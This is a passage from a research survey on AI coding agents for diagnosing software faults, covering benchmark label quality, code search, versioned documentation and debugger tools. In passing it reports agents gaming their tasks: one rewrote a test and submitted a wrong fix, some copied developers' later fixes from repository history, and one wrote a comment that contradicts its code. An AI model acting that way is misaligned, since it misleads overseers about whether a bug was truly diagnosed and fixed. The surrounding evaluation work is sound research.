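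Most of the outdated labels were on review comments. The original study labelled these comments without the surrounding discussion, which often settled a case marked "unclear". If the rate of 20 in 28 holds for all 59 disputes, about 42 of the 135 labels need changing. Someone who labelled every comment correctly would then score at most 69%, so the agents' scores of 59% to 64% may be close to the highest these labels allow.

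An agent can lose a point by reading the code change, as one of the disputed commits shows. The commit message announced a fix to a check for an empty list, and the human label was "corrective". The commit actually replaced `list.size()==0` with `list.isEmpty()`, which does the same thing, and changed some logging. An agent that opened the change could see that it was a clean-up, but lost a point because that answer didn't match the label.

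In the specification cases, the guidelines are unclear about which label applies. For example, a test that checks a bug fix could count as part of the fix or as a test. A fairer score would accept either label until someone settles the rule.

These diagnoses don't show how accurate the agents were. The paper describes no second annotator, and a label that needs updating does not prove that any particular model's answer was right. Härtel also examined only disagreements between models and annotators. Correcting those labels will tend to raise the models' scores, because cases where a model and an annotator made the same mistake still count as correct. A better check would be to have people relabel a random sample with access to the full repository but not to the models' answers.

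Risse and Böhme's agent failed on 13 of 100 fixes. They too doubted the human label in three of these cases, though they note that they are not Linux kernel experts and cannot be certain. In four others, the right commit was not in the folder they had given the agent.

### Newer models on a different task

Härtel's results come from models that were already old in April 2026, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Yu and colleagues had used. Each configuration labelled each item only once, at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run. Nobody appears to have repeated the four tasks with newer models.

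The closest newer comparison favours agents much more strongly. Risse and Böhme ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 Linux bug fixes. The model reached an F1 score of 0.65 in an earlier system that supplies it with prepared context, where the much weaker GPT-4o-mini reached 0.64. Claude reached 0.81 as an agent searching the folder of earlier commits. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this result, because the agent did as well on 100 fixes that developers published after the model's training data ended.

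Much of the gain probably came from giving the agent more to search. The earlier system starts from the commits that `git blame` returns for the lines a fix removed, and that list can be empty or lack the right commit. On the 100 newer fixes, Opus 4.5 scored 0.48 when it had to choose from such a list and 0.82 when it could search the whole folder. In Härtel's tasks, the prepared context always included the item itself, and many of the disputes were about definitions, so a search had less to find.

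Shell access alone is not enough, however. Lyu and colleagues also tested mini-SWE-agent, a general-purpose shell agent, with the small model GPT-5-mini. Their text and results table give different F1 scores for it, but all are below 0.3. Their own agent, with the same model and five specialised tools, scored 0.75 on Linux. The shell agent was usually right when it named a commit, but it rarely named one. It used almost ten times as many tokens as their agent, many of them on repeated inspection that Lyu and colleagues describe as unfocused. A limit of 300 seconds per case may also have cut some searches short.

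General-purpose tools can work well even with a cheap model. Risse and Böhme got an F1 score of 0.79 from MiniMax-M2.5 at about $0.04 per fix, but they had already narrowed the search by collecting the relevant files' histories in one folder.

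## Finding the right code and the current documentation

Härtel's agents explored repositories with shell commands, and Risse and Böhme's agent found most of its answers by searching for short strings from a fix. This works when an agent can guess a word that appears in the code, but a user's complaint that a page "gets slower and slower" offers few clues about what to search for. Other kinds of search don't depend on a shared word, but they have their own weaknesses. An agent may also need documentation for the library versions that the project uses.

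### Three ways to search a project

Suppose an agent has all the code of the slow webcam page from the constructed bug report. The simplest option is a keyword search with `grep`. For example, `grep -rn "predict(" src` looks for `predict(` in every file in the folder `src` and might print this:

```
src/classify.js:4:  const output = model.predict(input);
```

The agent now has a file and line number, so it can open the function. The search needs no preparation and always covers the current files. But a search for "memory" or "leak" would miss `classify`, which contains neither word because its fault is a missing call.

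Plain `grep` doesn't rank its results. BM25, a common formula for ranking files by keyword, scores a file higher if it contains more of the query's words, especially words that are rare in the project, and corrects for the file's length.

Embedding search, also called semantic or dense search, compares meanings instead of words. It works as follows:

1. A program splits the project's files into chunks of, say, 1,000 characters.
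2. An encoder, a model trained to give similar texts similar representations, turns each chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers).
3. The program stores the vectors in an index.
4. When the agent searches, the encoder turns the query into a vector too, and the program returns the chunks with the most similar vectors.

The usual measure of similarity between a query q and a chunk v is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

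sim(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A search for "recognise what the camera sees" could find `classify`, although the function contains none of those words. But a chunk can cut a function in half, and a large project may have many similar passages. Similarity is also a clumsy way to trace an exact name across files.

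Graph search follows the connections between pieces of code. A parser, which works out the structure of code without running it, lists the project's files, classes, functions and variables. These are the nodes of the graph, and an edge joins two of them if one contains, imports, calls or inherits from the other. An agent could start at `classify`, follow the calls back to the function that runs it on each webcam picture, and from there reach the code that starts the camera. The graph may lack calls whose targets are determined only while the program runs, which are common in JavaScript.

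Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, extend the graph to the libraries a project has installed. For example, a file in Scrapy, a Python tool for collecting data from websites, imports the module `html` from a library called w3lib. Their system adds an edge from that file to `w3lib/html.py`, so a search can continue into the library's own code. If the starting point has weight w, a piece of code n steps away gets the score

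w / (n + 1)

and the search abandons a path once the score drops below a threshold. With w = 1 and a threshold of 0.3, it would go two steps (scores of 1/2 and 1/3) and stop before the third (1/4).

Many code editors offer a simpler form of structural search, which finds a function's definition or every place that uses it. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) gives the example of a function called `getUser`. A keyword search returns every line that mentions the name, while a definition lookup goes straight to the definition.

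### Precision and recall

Suppose the agent needs four files to diagnose the slow page: `classify.js`, `camera.js` (which calls it), `model.js` (which loads the model) and `package-lock.json` (which records the exact version of TensorFlow.js). It searches for "predict" and opens the five files that contain the word: the first three of those it needs, a test and an unrelated demo.

Precision is the share of the retrieved files that the agent needed, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the needed files that it retrieved, here 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two:

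F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

An agent can get perfect recall by opening every file, but its precision will be very low and its context may fill up. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which isn't always sensible. In this example the two extra files do little harm, but without `package-lock.json` the agent can't tell whether an old copy of the library is causing the problem.

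### How much of the needed code agents find

*ContextBench* (2026) measures precision and recall on 1,136 real issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The issues come from four existing benchmarks, and the selection favours hard ones, such as those that few agents had solved or those whose fixes touched scattered files.

Each issue comes with a fix that is known to work. Experienced developers started from the lines it changed, traced the functions, classes and data they depended on, and marked the code needed to resolve the issue. This took about 40 minutes per issue. GPT-5 received only the marked code and had five attempts to write a fix. If one of them passed the project's tests, a second developer removed anything unnecessary from the marked code. If none did, two more developers tried in turn, and the three agreed on a final version. On average, they marked about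 460 lines in four files per issue.

Different fixes for the same issue seem to need mostly the same code. On 82 issues with two working fixes, the code marked for one fix overlapped by about 95% with the code marked for the other.

*ContextBench* compares five harnesses on 500 of the issues, all with GPT-5:

| Harness | How it searches | File precision | File recall | File F1 | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
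| mini-SWE-agent | Plain shell commands | 0.709 | 0.682 | 0.634 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special commands for browsing files | 0.537 | 0.726 | 0.544 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special commands for browsing files | 0.400 | 0.733 | 0.463 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | Graph of the repository | 0.336 | 0.717 | 0.403 | 51.2% |
| Agentless | Embedding search in a fixed series of steps | 0.352 | 0.609 | 0.390 | 45.2% |

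The plain shell has by far the best F1, so *ContextBench* concludes that the other harnesses may be over-engineered. But the plain shell fixed fewer issues than three of the four elaborate harnesses. Those three also had higher recall, so the extra files they opened may have done little harm. The gap between Prometheus and the plain shell is only 20 issues out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. The results therefore show that elaborate search gains little for its complexity, but they don't show that it is useless.

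Agentless appears to have the best F1 for individual lines, at 0.376 against 0.312 for the plain shell, but its figure is probably not comparable with the others. Averaging the F1 scores of each issue should give a lower result than calculating F1 from the average precision and recall. It does for the other four harnesses, but for Agentless the two numbers are identical.

Changing the model made more difference than changing the harness. With the plain shell, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 53.0% of the issues, GPT-5 47.2%, Devstral 2 40.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.4%. GPT-5 read the code in about six steps of 119 lines each, while Devstral 2 took 22 steps of 12 lines each and cost twice as much. None of the models had a line-level F1 above 0.35, so even when they found the right files, they read many irrelevant lines or missed many relevant ones.

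These models are about a year old, but newer ones still miss important files. Qin and Xie (2026) report in *Agent Retrieval Bench* that OpenAI's Codex found none of the needed files in 27% to 29% of tasks, whether it ran on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The benchmark counts a file as relevant if the agent needs it next, such as the test for a piece of code, even if the file doesn't resemble the request.

### What agents open and what they use

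Before submitting a fix, each agent in *ContextBench* had to list the lines it considered essential. The benchmark compares this list with the code the agent had opened and calculates a "usage drop", which is higher when more of the opened code is missing from the list. The drop was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. *ContextBench* takes this as a sign that agents often find the right code and then fail to use it.

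The two models with the largest drop also fixed the fewest issues, which fits that explanation. However, the list is the agent's own account of what mattered, and it can omit a function the agent relied on or include one that had no effect on the fix. To test that explanation, one could put the dropped lines back into the context just before the agent writes its fix and see whether it fixes more issues.

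Agents doing research on the web have a similar problem. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), keyword search often returned the right documents, but the agent did not always open them or use them well.

Giving a model the right code can help it a lot. *VulContextBench* (2026) covers 111 code changes that each introduced a security flaw. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0% of attempts when it saw only the change, and in 75.1% when it also saw the relevant surrounding code. Diagnosing a flaw is closer to assigning a root cause than fixing a bug is, so this supports Yu and colleagues' conjecture that missing code can hold a model back. But two AI agents had proposed the relevant code, and a human annotator had checked it line by line. The 48-point gain therefore shows how much a nearly perfect search would help, and an agent that has to search for itself will gain less.

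### Keyword search against embedding search

In code search benchmarks, embeddings usually beat keywords by a wide margin, yet many coding agents do well with `grep`. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the technology company Ant Group, examines why. Its queries describe changes to real projects, and the right answers are the source files that developers edited.

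One query concerns `reset_index`, a function in the Python table library pandas that rejected a kind of input its documentation allowed. The correct file was `pandas/core/frame.py`. When a language model described the problem in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked this file first and embedding search ranked it seventh. With the developer's original title, embedding search ranked the file first and BM25 ranked it eighth, because the title began with "DOC" and ended with "as docs state", which made BM25 favour documentation files.

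Much of the lead that embeddings usually have over BM25 comes from how researchers set up the comparison. Xue and colleagues score each ranking from 0 to 1, giving more credit when the right files appear near the top of the first ten results. On 472 issue descriptions, embeddings led BM25 by 0.121 when both searched chunks of 1,000 characters. BM25 is better suited to long inputs, and the lead shrank to 0.034 when it searched whole files. On the text of pull requests, which is often less precise, embeddings kept a lead of 0.059 to 0.125.

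Embedding search's remaining lead over BM25 was largest on queries that lacked the rare words found in the code. Xue and colleagues therefore had a language model add likely function names, file names and error messages to each query. This raised BM25's score on the issue descriptions from 0.498 to 0.613, above the 0.532 that embedding search scored with the original queries. BM25 also scored slightly higher on pull requests, though the difference was within the margin of error. The same additions helped embedding search much less.

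This may explain why agents do well with `grep`, since a capable model can predict the name a programmer would have chosen and try another if the first fails. But these well-known projects may have been in the model's training data. Its predictions would probably be less accurate for an obscure library, such as some of the third-party ones in Quan and colleagues' study.

Xue and colleagues also gave an agent different search tools while keeping the model, Qwen3.5-122B, the same. The agent succeeded if it edited exactly the right files. On 96 tasks, the results were:

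| Search tool | Edited exactly the right files |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted shell, including `grep` | 13.5% |
| Keyword index (BM25) | 16.7% |
| Embedding index | 14.6% |
| Automatic choice between the two indexes | 17.7% |

All of these differences could be due to chance, though a test with 96 tasks could also miss a real difference of several points. The average also doesn't show that the agent with embeddings found at least one right file more often than the agent with BM25 when a query had few rare words, and less often when it had many. The choice of model again mattered more. On 30 of the tasks, success ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the model.

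In the first version of this experiment, which gave a very different result, the shell agent succeeded on 33.3% of 30 tasks, twice as many as the agent with a keyword index. But the repositories still contained the later fixes, and the shell agent had read one in eight of its 30 runs. When Xue and colleagues removed the fixes, its score fell to 13.3%. Tests of whether an agent can diagnose old faults from code need the same precaution, although in an actual fault study the fix is legitimate evidence.

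### When a shell is enough

The case for using no index is that a capable model can adapt its searches, read whole files and follow exact names, and nobody has to build or update an index. Results from agents support this. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) found that a graph-based agent trailed a `grep`-based one by 23.7 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug-fixing tasks. In a pilot on 20 tasks, agents given an optional tool for following calls mostly kept using `grep`.

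Agents may also skip an index they have. CNCF's *benchmarking ai agent retrieval strategies on kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 that could search both an index and a local copy of Kubernetes, a large server-management system hosted by the CNCF foundation. When a bug report named specific files, the agents went straight to those files, so the experiment had to require the agents to search the index. Skipping the index makes sense when the report says where to look, but it does not show how useful the index is when the report gives no location.

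Two other results often cited in this debate are weaker evidence about code. Xue and colleagues cite a report from Augment Code, a vendor of coding assistants, which found that embeddings were not what limited its agent on a bug-fixing benchmark, but the company was evaluating its own system. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) found that `grep` beat embedding search in several agent harnesses, but the agents were answering 116 questions about old chat conversations, which contain many names and dates that a keyword search can match.

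### When an index helps

A semantic search index is most useful when the agent can describe what the code does but can't guess its wording. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) compared semantic search with `grep` in small models trained to find code. The models with semantic search did better at every stage of training. They also learned to finish after a few searches, while those with `grep` kept trying different terms. Small models are presumably worse at guessing names, so a stronger model might gain less from semantic search.

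*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for an embedding index. Four models answered 720 questions about 15 Python projects. They got 65.2% right with the index and 46.2% with `grep` and similar commands, and each correct answer cost more than twice as much with the commands.

However, the two systems differed in more than their search method. In the `grep` system, a main agent sent a second agent to search and received only a condensed result. This is meant to keep clutter out of the main agent's context, but 41.8% of the system's failures arose at the hand-off, usually without any sign of an error. Even if all of those answers had been correct, the `grep` system would have reached about 61%, still below 65%. The average also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Flash, which did 50 points better with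 the index, while the other three models did 6 to 11 points better.

For a fault study, it makes sense to start with the shell and add embedding search for reports that describe only what the user saw. In Xue and colleagues' tests, merging the two rankings beat either one alone, and none of their attempts to predict the better method for a given query worked reliably. An index also takes fewer resources per search when many issues concern the same project. But those issues may date from different years, so the agent needs the code as it stood at the time of each one. Somebody has to update the index for every version, while `grep` works on any version the agent checks out.

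### Documentation for the installed version

Finding the right code doesn't help much if the agent misuses the library functions it calls. A model's training data covers many versions of a library, and the version it covers best may not be the one installed.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write code for a specific library version. Its 328 programming problems cover changes in 26 Python libraries. Each problem names a version, and tests check whether the solution works with it. In one problem, the model had to draw a violin plot (a kind of chart) with Seaborn 0.13.0 and adjust its smoothness. GPT-4o-mini used the setting `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

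GPT-4.1 solved 48.5% of the problems by itself and 58.5% when it also received up to three documents from an embedding search of the relevant documentation. One reason many problems remained unsolved is that the search found only about half of the documents each problem needed, although the collection contained just 536. Running the code helped more than the search did, and GPT-4.1 solved 63.4% when it could see the error from a simple test and revise its failed solutions.

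Retrieving more documents sometimes lowered the success rate. OpenHands LM, a smaller model, solved 34.8% of the problems with one document and 28.9% with three. Other models improved with the extra documents, so the best number depends on the model.

Adding a web search tool didn't reliably help either. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 45.1% by itself and between 44.1% and 46.5% as an agent with one of three search tools. GPT-4o fell from 49.1% to between 23.9% and 33.5%. Misra and colleagues don't separate the effect of the search results from that of the agent harness, so these losses may not come from misleading pages.

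### Why an agent may not look

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of three Python libraries. Even these two models scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had stayed the same. The work comes from JetBrains, which sells programming tools, and Delft University of Technology.

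In one task, models had to fill in a missing function call in real code. A description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the required version number made no measurable difference. Documentation probably helps with version problems less than the 10-to-20-point gain suggests, because the description also reveals what the programmer was trying to do.

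The models in this test had no tools, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that tools would not necessarily help. An agent looks something up when it notices a gap in its knowledge. If it doesn't know that a function has changed, it writes the call it remembers, and if the old call still runs, no error prompts it to check. Instead of letting the agent decide what to retrieve, the harness could read the version numbers from the project's files and supply the matching documentation. Even then, the agent may not follow it. A coding agent discussed later overrode current documentation.

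An agent can also read the installed library's source code, which always matches the version in use. Le-Anh and colleagues prepared 316 tasks with both older and newer versions of the libraries. They report that code from the installed library helped models more than official documentation for the same version. Documentation can be missing or incomplete, while the source code shows exactly which settings a function accepts.

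Release notes list what changed in each version, but they often lack a separate section for functions that developers should stop using. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) found such a section in only 38 of the 165 releases it examined. Keyword search still works well. Fifteen word stems, such as "deprecat", "instead" and "renam", covered more than 99% of the relevant entries, though the researchers had drawn the stems from those same entries.

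The latest documentation can mislead an agent that is studying past faults. If a bug report from 2021 describes a leak that TensorFlow.js has since fixed, an agent that reads only about the latest release may blame the web page for a fault that was in the library. The agent should look for the version in the bug report or in the project's `package-lock.json` from that time, and then read that version's source. If the user gave no version and never posted the project, the agent has only the date of the report, which rules out later releases but doesn't show how old the user's copy was.

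## Giving an agent a debugger

Reading the right version of the source code lets an agent learn what a program can do, but the agent has to run the program and inspect its state to find out what happened on a particular run. Yu and colleagues therefore list debuggers as a requirement.

Repair agents, which try to fix reported bugs, have mostly worked without a debugger. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) followed five of them through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects. The agents ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three let the model choose its own actions, and their tools did little more than view files, edit files and run shell commands, most often to run a Python file. Ceka and colleagues found no debugger or program analyser among these tools and recommend richer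 ones. But a study of agents without a debugger can't show whether one would have helped.

### Inspecting a program in debug-gym

Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *debug-gym*, made that comparison. Their environment gives an agent a copy of a faulty Python project and up to five tools. `listdir` lists a folder, `view` shows a file, `rewrite` replaces lines of code, `eval` runs the tests, and `pdb` passes a command to Python's standard debugger, which is also called pdb. These are the main debugger commands:

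| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `b 42` | Sets a breakpoint, so that the program pauses when it reaches line 42 |
| `c` | Continues to the next breakpoint |
| `n` | Runs the current line and pauses at the next one |
| `s` | Steps into the function that the current line calls |
| `p total` | Prints the value of `total`, or of any other Python expression |

An agent has 50 steps and may edit the code ten times. The harness runs the tests after every edit, and the agent succeeds once they all pass. It can read the tests but not change them.

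In one of the paper's examples, a program downloads a table of Titanic passengers and calculates the median fare on line 10 with `df['Price'].median()`. It stops with the error `KeyError: 'Price'`. The agent gives the debugger three commands:

```
b 10
c
p df.columns
```

The paper prints the commands without any reasoning, but they work as a test of a hypothesis. A natural hypothesis is that the column has a different name, probably `fare`, as in widely used copies of this table. The debugger's list of columns at line 10 contains neither `Price` nor `fare`, but it does contain `prix`, which is French for "price", so the column does have a different name, though not the expected one. The agent changes the name to `prix`, and the program prints a median of 14.4542. An empty list would have suggested a problem with the download instead.

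The word `prix` appears nowhere in the code or the error message, so an agent could not have found it by reading them.

### Scores with and without the debugger

Yuan and colleagues compared an agent that had all the tools with one that lacked only `pdb`. They used three task sets: 133 short coding exercises (Aider), ten short buggy programs suited to a debugger (Mini-nightmare), and 300 real bug reports (SWE-bench Lite). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without and with the debugger, averaged over three runs, for all but the two weakest models.

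| Model | Aider | Mini-nightmare | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4 / 56.9 | 56.7 / 36.7 | 2.4 / 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 / 69.7 | 40.0 / 40.0 | 19.1 / 17.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7 / 79.9 | 83.3 / 93.3 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.7 / 82.0 | 83.3 / 100 | – |
| o1-preview | 90.5 / 89.0 | 100 / 100 | 10.7 / 30.2 |
| o3-mini | 95.2 / 95.2 | 100 / 96.7 | 8.5 / 22.1 |
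| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 93.3 / 96.7 | 37.2 / 48.4 |

On SWE-bench Lite, o1-preview gained 19.5 points, o3-mini 13.6 and Claude 11.2. These gains are large enough to trust, because the standard deviation between runs was about two points or less. GPT-4o's loss of about nine exercises on Aider may also be real. The Mini-nightmare results are much weaker evidence, because they come from only 30 attempts, three runs on each of ten programs. The Qwen model's rise to 100% came from five more successes, and Llama's fall from six fewer.

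It is less clear that the debugger itself caused the three large gains. The agent without it had no shell, and adding a print statement used up one of its ten edits. The prompts also differed, since only the agent with the debugger was told to gather information before proposing a fix. Without the debugger, o1-preview and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite, although they did far better than GPT-4o on Aider. Most models without the debugger mainly rewrote code, so these two may have used up their edits on guesses. The gains therefore show that agents do better when they can inspect a running program, but not whether they need a debugger to do so. According to Microsoft's *Debug-gym* page, the environment now includes shells and `grep`, so a fairer comparison would be easy to run.

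Yuan and colleagues use only charts to show how often agents called the debugger. On Aider, GPT-4o and the Llama models called it most, with no clear benefit. Yuan and colleagues think these models gave commands without a strategy because their training data contained few records of people debugging. Some models did better when they got the debugger only after their fifth edit. On SWE-bench Lite, this raised GPT-4o's score to 23.6% and Claude's to 52.1%.

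These scores are now history, as all of the models date from early 2025 or before.

### A separate agent for debugging

*Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) gives the debugger to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context that the main agent calls like a tool. The main agent sends it a failing test and a question, such as what value a variable has at a certain line. The sub-agent, which cannot edit files, sets breakpoints and inspects values for up to 25 steps. It then returns an answer with the values it saw and where it saw them.

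One bug was in Faker, a Python library that generates made-up data. A user asked for a random time up to one week ago and got an error about an empty range, which started at 0 and ended at −604,800. An agent without the debugger added print statements, failed to find the cause, rewrote the test and submitted a wrong fix. The sub-agent stepped through the test and found that the function `_safe_now()` returned 1 January 1970 instead of the current time. Computers commonly count that date as time zero, so a week earlier is a negative number and the range ended before it began. The user's report already contained a strong clue, because a week has exactly 604,800 seconds.

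Garg and Huang tested four set-ups on 186 Java bugs. The table shows the percentage repaired:

| Set-up | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2 | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| Debugger tools given to the main agent | 60.8 | 70.4 | 64.5 |
| Optional sub-agent | 64.0 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Sub-agent required before the first edit | 73.1 | 82.3 | 85.5 |

The required sub-agent repaired 18 to 24 more bugs than the agent with no debugger. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to produce gains of that size in all three models. Chance could easily explain the optional sub-agent's gains of two to five points.

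The debugger may not account for all of the larger gains. The requirement also stops an agent from editing before it has investigated, and Garg and Huang didn't test the same rule with another tool, such as a shell. Extra computation could have helped too. GPT-5 used almost three times as many tokens with the required sub-agent as without a debugger, counting both agents. That explanation works less well for Sonnet, which used only about 13% more tokens and still gained nearly ten points.

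Sonnet did 11 points worse when it had the debugger tools directly, but the whole loss came from bugs on which it never used them. It called a debugger tool on only 17 bugs and repaired 14 of those, compared with 11 when it had no debugger. The loss therefore doesn't show that using raw debugger commands confuses an agent. Either the longer list of tools distracted Sonnet or the two runs differed by chance.

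Agents often ignored the sub-agent too when they had the choice. On 400 Python tasks, GPT-5 called it in 61%, Haiku in 33% and Sonnet in 8%. Their scores rose by 5.0, 4.2 and 0.8 points, respectively.

Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee found no benefit from a debugging sub-agent in a pilot experiment (*Pdb or Not to Be*, 2026). They ran two open-weight models once each on SWE-bench Verified. With a shell, Nemotron-3-Ultra repaired 55.6% of the bugs and GPT-OSS-120B repaired 58.4%. With a debugging sub-agent, they repaired 52.4% and 53.8%. The case for a sub-agent thus rests mainly on the Java bugs and on making the agent use it.

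### Would print statements do as well?

In the Titanic example, `print(df.columns)` would have shown the same column name. Print statements can also be more efficient. A person can step through code with little effort, but an agent makes a full model call for every debugger command. With a single call, it can write a script that prints ten values.

*Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sent 29 commands to pdb without clear progress. It was debugging a function in the astronomy library Astropy that gave a wrong answer without crashing. The researchers built a debugger that works on whole functions. One command returns a function's inputs, its result and every change it made to its variables. In the Astropy case, such a record shows correct data going into a function called `_cstack` and a wrong table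 coming out. The agent can then pause the program only when `_cstack` receives data of that shape, and see that the function fills part of the table with ones instead of copying the input.

Two existing agents resolved 6.2% to 18.5% more tasks with this debugger. So part of the trouble with debuggers is that their commands suit people better than models. But the result doesn't show that an agent with a shell needs a debugger.

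Magnuson and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, with three runs of each agent on all 500 tasks:

| Model | Shell only | Debugger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% |

Replacing the shell with a debugger did clear harm, and adding the debugger to the shell made almost no difference. The debugger might still have been worth having if it repaired different bugs. In any single pair of runs it seemed to, but repeated runs of the same agent also repair different bugs. Magnuson and colleagues therefore estimated the chance that at least one of two runs repairs a given bug. For one run of each agent, it is

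P = 1 − (fₛ / 3) × (f_d / 3)

where fₛ and f_d are the numbers of failures in three runs with the shell and three with the debugger. Suppose each agent repairs a certain bug in one run out of three. A single comparison then has a 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 22% chance of crediting the bug to the debugger alone, although the agents are equally good at it.

Averaged over all tasks, one run with the shell and one with the debugger together repaired 60.3% of the bugs for Nemotron and 60.0% for GPT-OSS. Two runs with the shell repaired 62.7% and 64.7%, so a second run with the shell helped more than a run with the debugger.

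This is good evidence for the objection, at least for ordinary Python bugs. But the models may have had much more training with shells than with debuggers, and the tasks include few failures that depend on a long build-up of state. A debugger may also be more useful in Java, where adding a print statement requires recompiling the program.

A print statement may even work better than a debugger for the slow webcam page. Logging `tf.memory()` every 50 predictions would show in one run whether the number of tensors keeps rising, while pausing the page twice would give only two readings.

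### Whether stronger models gain less

In debug-gym, the stronger models gained more on real bugs, and GPT-4o and Llama gained little or nothing. In Debug2Fix, the required sub-agent added 12.9 points for GPT-5, 11.3 for Haiku and 9.8 for Sonnet. Sonnet gained the fewest points, but it had the highest score to begin with and so had fewer bugs left to repair. As a share of the bugs each model had failed to repair, the gains were 32%, 39% and 40%, so by that measure Sonnet benefited at least as much as the others.

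On short programs, the newest models have almost nothing to gain from a debugger. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 single-line faults in programming puzzle solutions, most of which were under 25 lines long, and had agents name the faulty line. Given only the code and the puzzle's description, Luna 6 found 98.2% of the faults, Qwen 3.8 found 98.8% and Sol 6.1 found 99.9%. The models might have known these puzzles from training, so the researchers also rewrote the programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops. Accuracy was still 96.7%, 97.9% and 99.9%, respectively.

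On the rewritten programs, telling the agents to run the code and use the debugger raised Luna's accuracy by 2.1 points and Qwen's by 1.3, which removed about 60% of their remaining errors. It also multiplied token use by 15 to 27. When the tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. They instead ran short test scripts or just read the code, and kept most of the accuracy gain. Sol ran a script in 98% of cases, although it had almost no errors to correct.

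These programs were tiny, each came with a precise description of what it should do, and the agents knew that each contained exactly one fault. Real projects have none of these advantages, so the near-perfect scores don't generalize to them.

### What a repair shows about the cause

Except for Daxerer and colleagues' work, these experiments measure how many bugs the agent repairs. A fault study must establish why the software failed, which a successful repair may not show.

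For example, wrapping the webcam page's prediction code in `tf.tidy()` would stop the slowdown whether the page had failed to release its own tensors or a library function had leaked some. An agent that stops once the page runs smoothly therefore hasn't learned whether to label the fault as the page's or the library's.

An agent can also make a test pass with a wrong explanation. In one of the Mini-nightmare programs, a shopping cart's total came to 10.225, and the test expected 10.23. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the debugger to evaluate `round(10.225, 2)` and then changed the rounding method, which made the test pass. Its comment in the code describes rounding halves to the nearest even digit, but the code rounds them up. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to Python 3's rule for halves, which isn't quite right either. The computer stores 10.225 as a very slightly smaller number, so it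 isn't an exact half and rounds to 10.22 under either rule.

An agent sometimes fixes a bug without diagnosing it. In an early run of Magnuson and colleagues' experiment, the agent with the shell searched the project's history, found the developers' fix and applied it.

Tests that an agent writes for itself offer even less protection. Ceka and colleagues found that 17% to 26% of SWE-agent's patched tasks had patches that passed the agent's own test for the bug but failed the benchmark's tests. The figure was 4% to 5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed series of steps. The agents' tests triggered the reported bug in only 41% to 57% of tasks. The models are old and current failure rates may be lower, but a test that never triggered the bug can't confirm its cause, whichever model wrote it.

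Repair scores also depend heavily on how much of the diagnosis the agent is given. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a set of 200 tasks on web applications, five agents each fixed about 96% of the bugs when they had a detailed description, but the best of 15 agents passed only 59% when it had to find the bug itself. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), knowing what went wrong for the user helped Sol 5.6 far more than knowing where to make the change. It resolved 2.9% of bugs unaided, 19.2% when told which lines the developers had changed, and 75.3% when given information from the users' bug reports.

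Conversely, a repair score can hide a correct diagnosis. Garg and Huang examined 50 failed repairs and found 17 in which the sub-agent had answered the question correctly but the main agent still wrote a wrong or incomplete fix. A fault study might have counted some of those failures as successes.

Scoring the explanation itself would be better. Daxerer and colleagues did this for a sample of 195 answers that named the faulty statement, and the agent's explanation identified the planted fault in 192 of them. With real bugs, a researcher could have the agent record the suspected cause, the value that cause would produce, the value observed and at least one rival cause that the observation rules out. Someone could then check the reasoning even if the agent never repaired anything.

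Such a test is impossible for many old bug reports because nobody can run the program any more. Garg and Huang selected bugs whose test environment worked, but in 18 of their 50 failures the debugging session still did not start, often because the project failed to build. A user's report about a web page on an old phone may come with no code. If the code is available but doesn't run, the agent can still read it or use a static analyser.

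## Using static analysers as evidence

A static analyser never runs the program, so some of the possibilities it reports don't occur in practice. It also misses faults that its rules don't describe.

### How an analyser follows data

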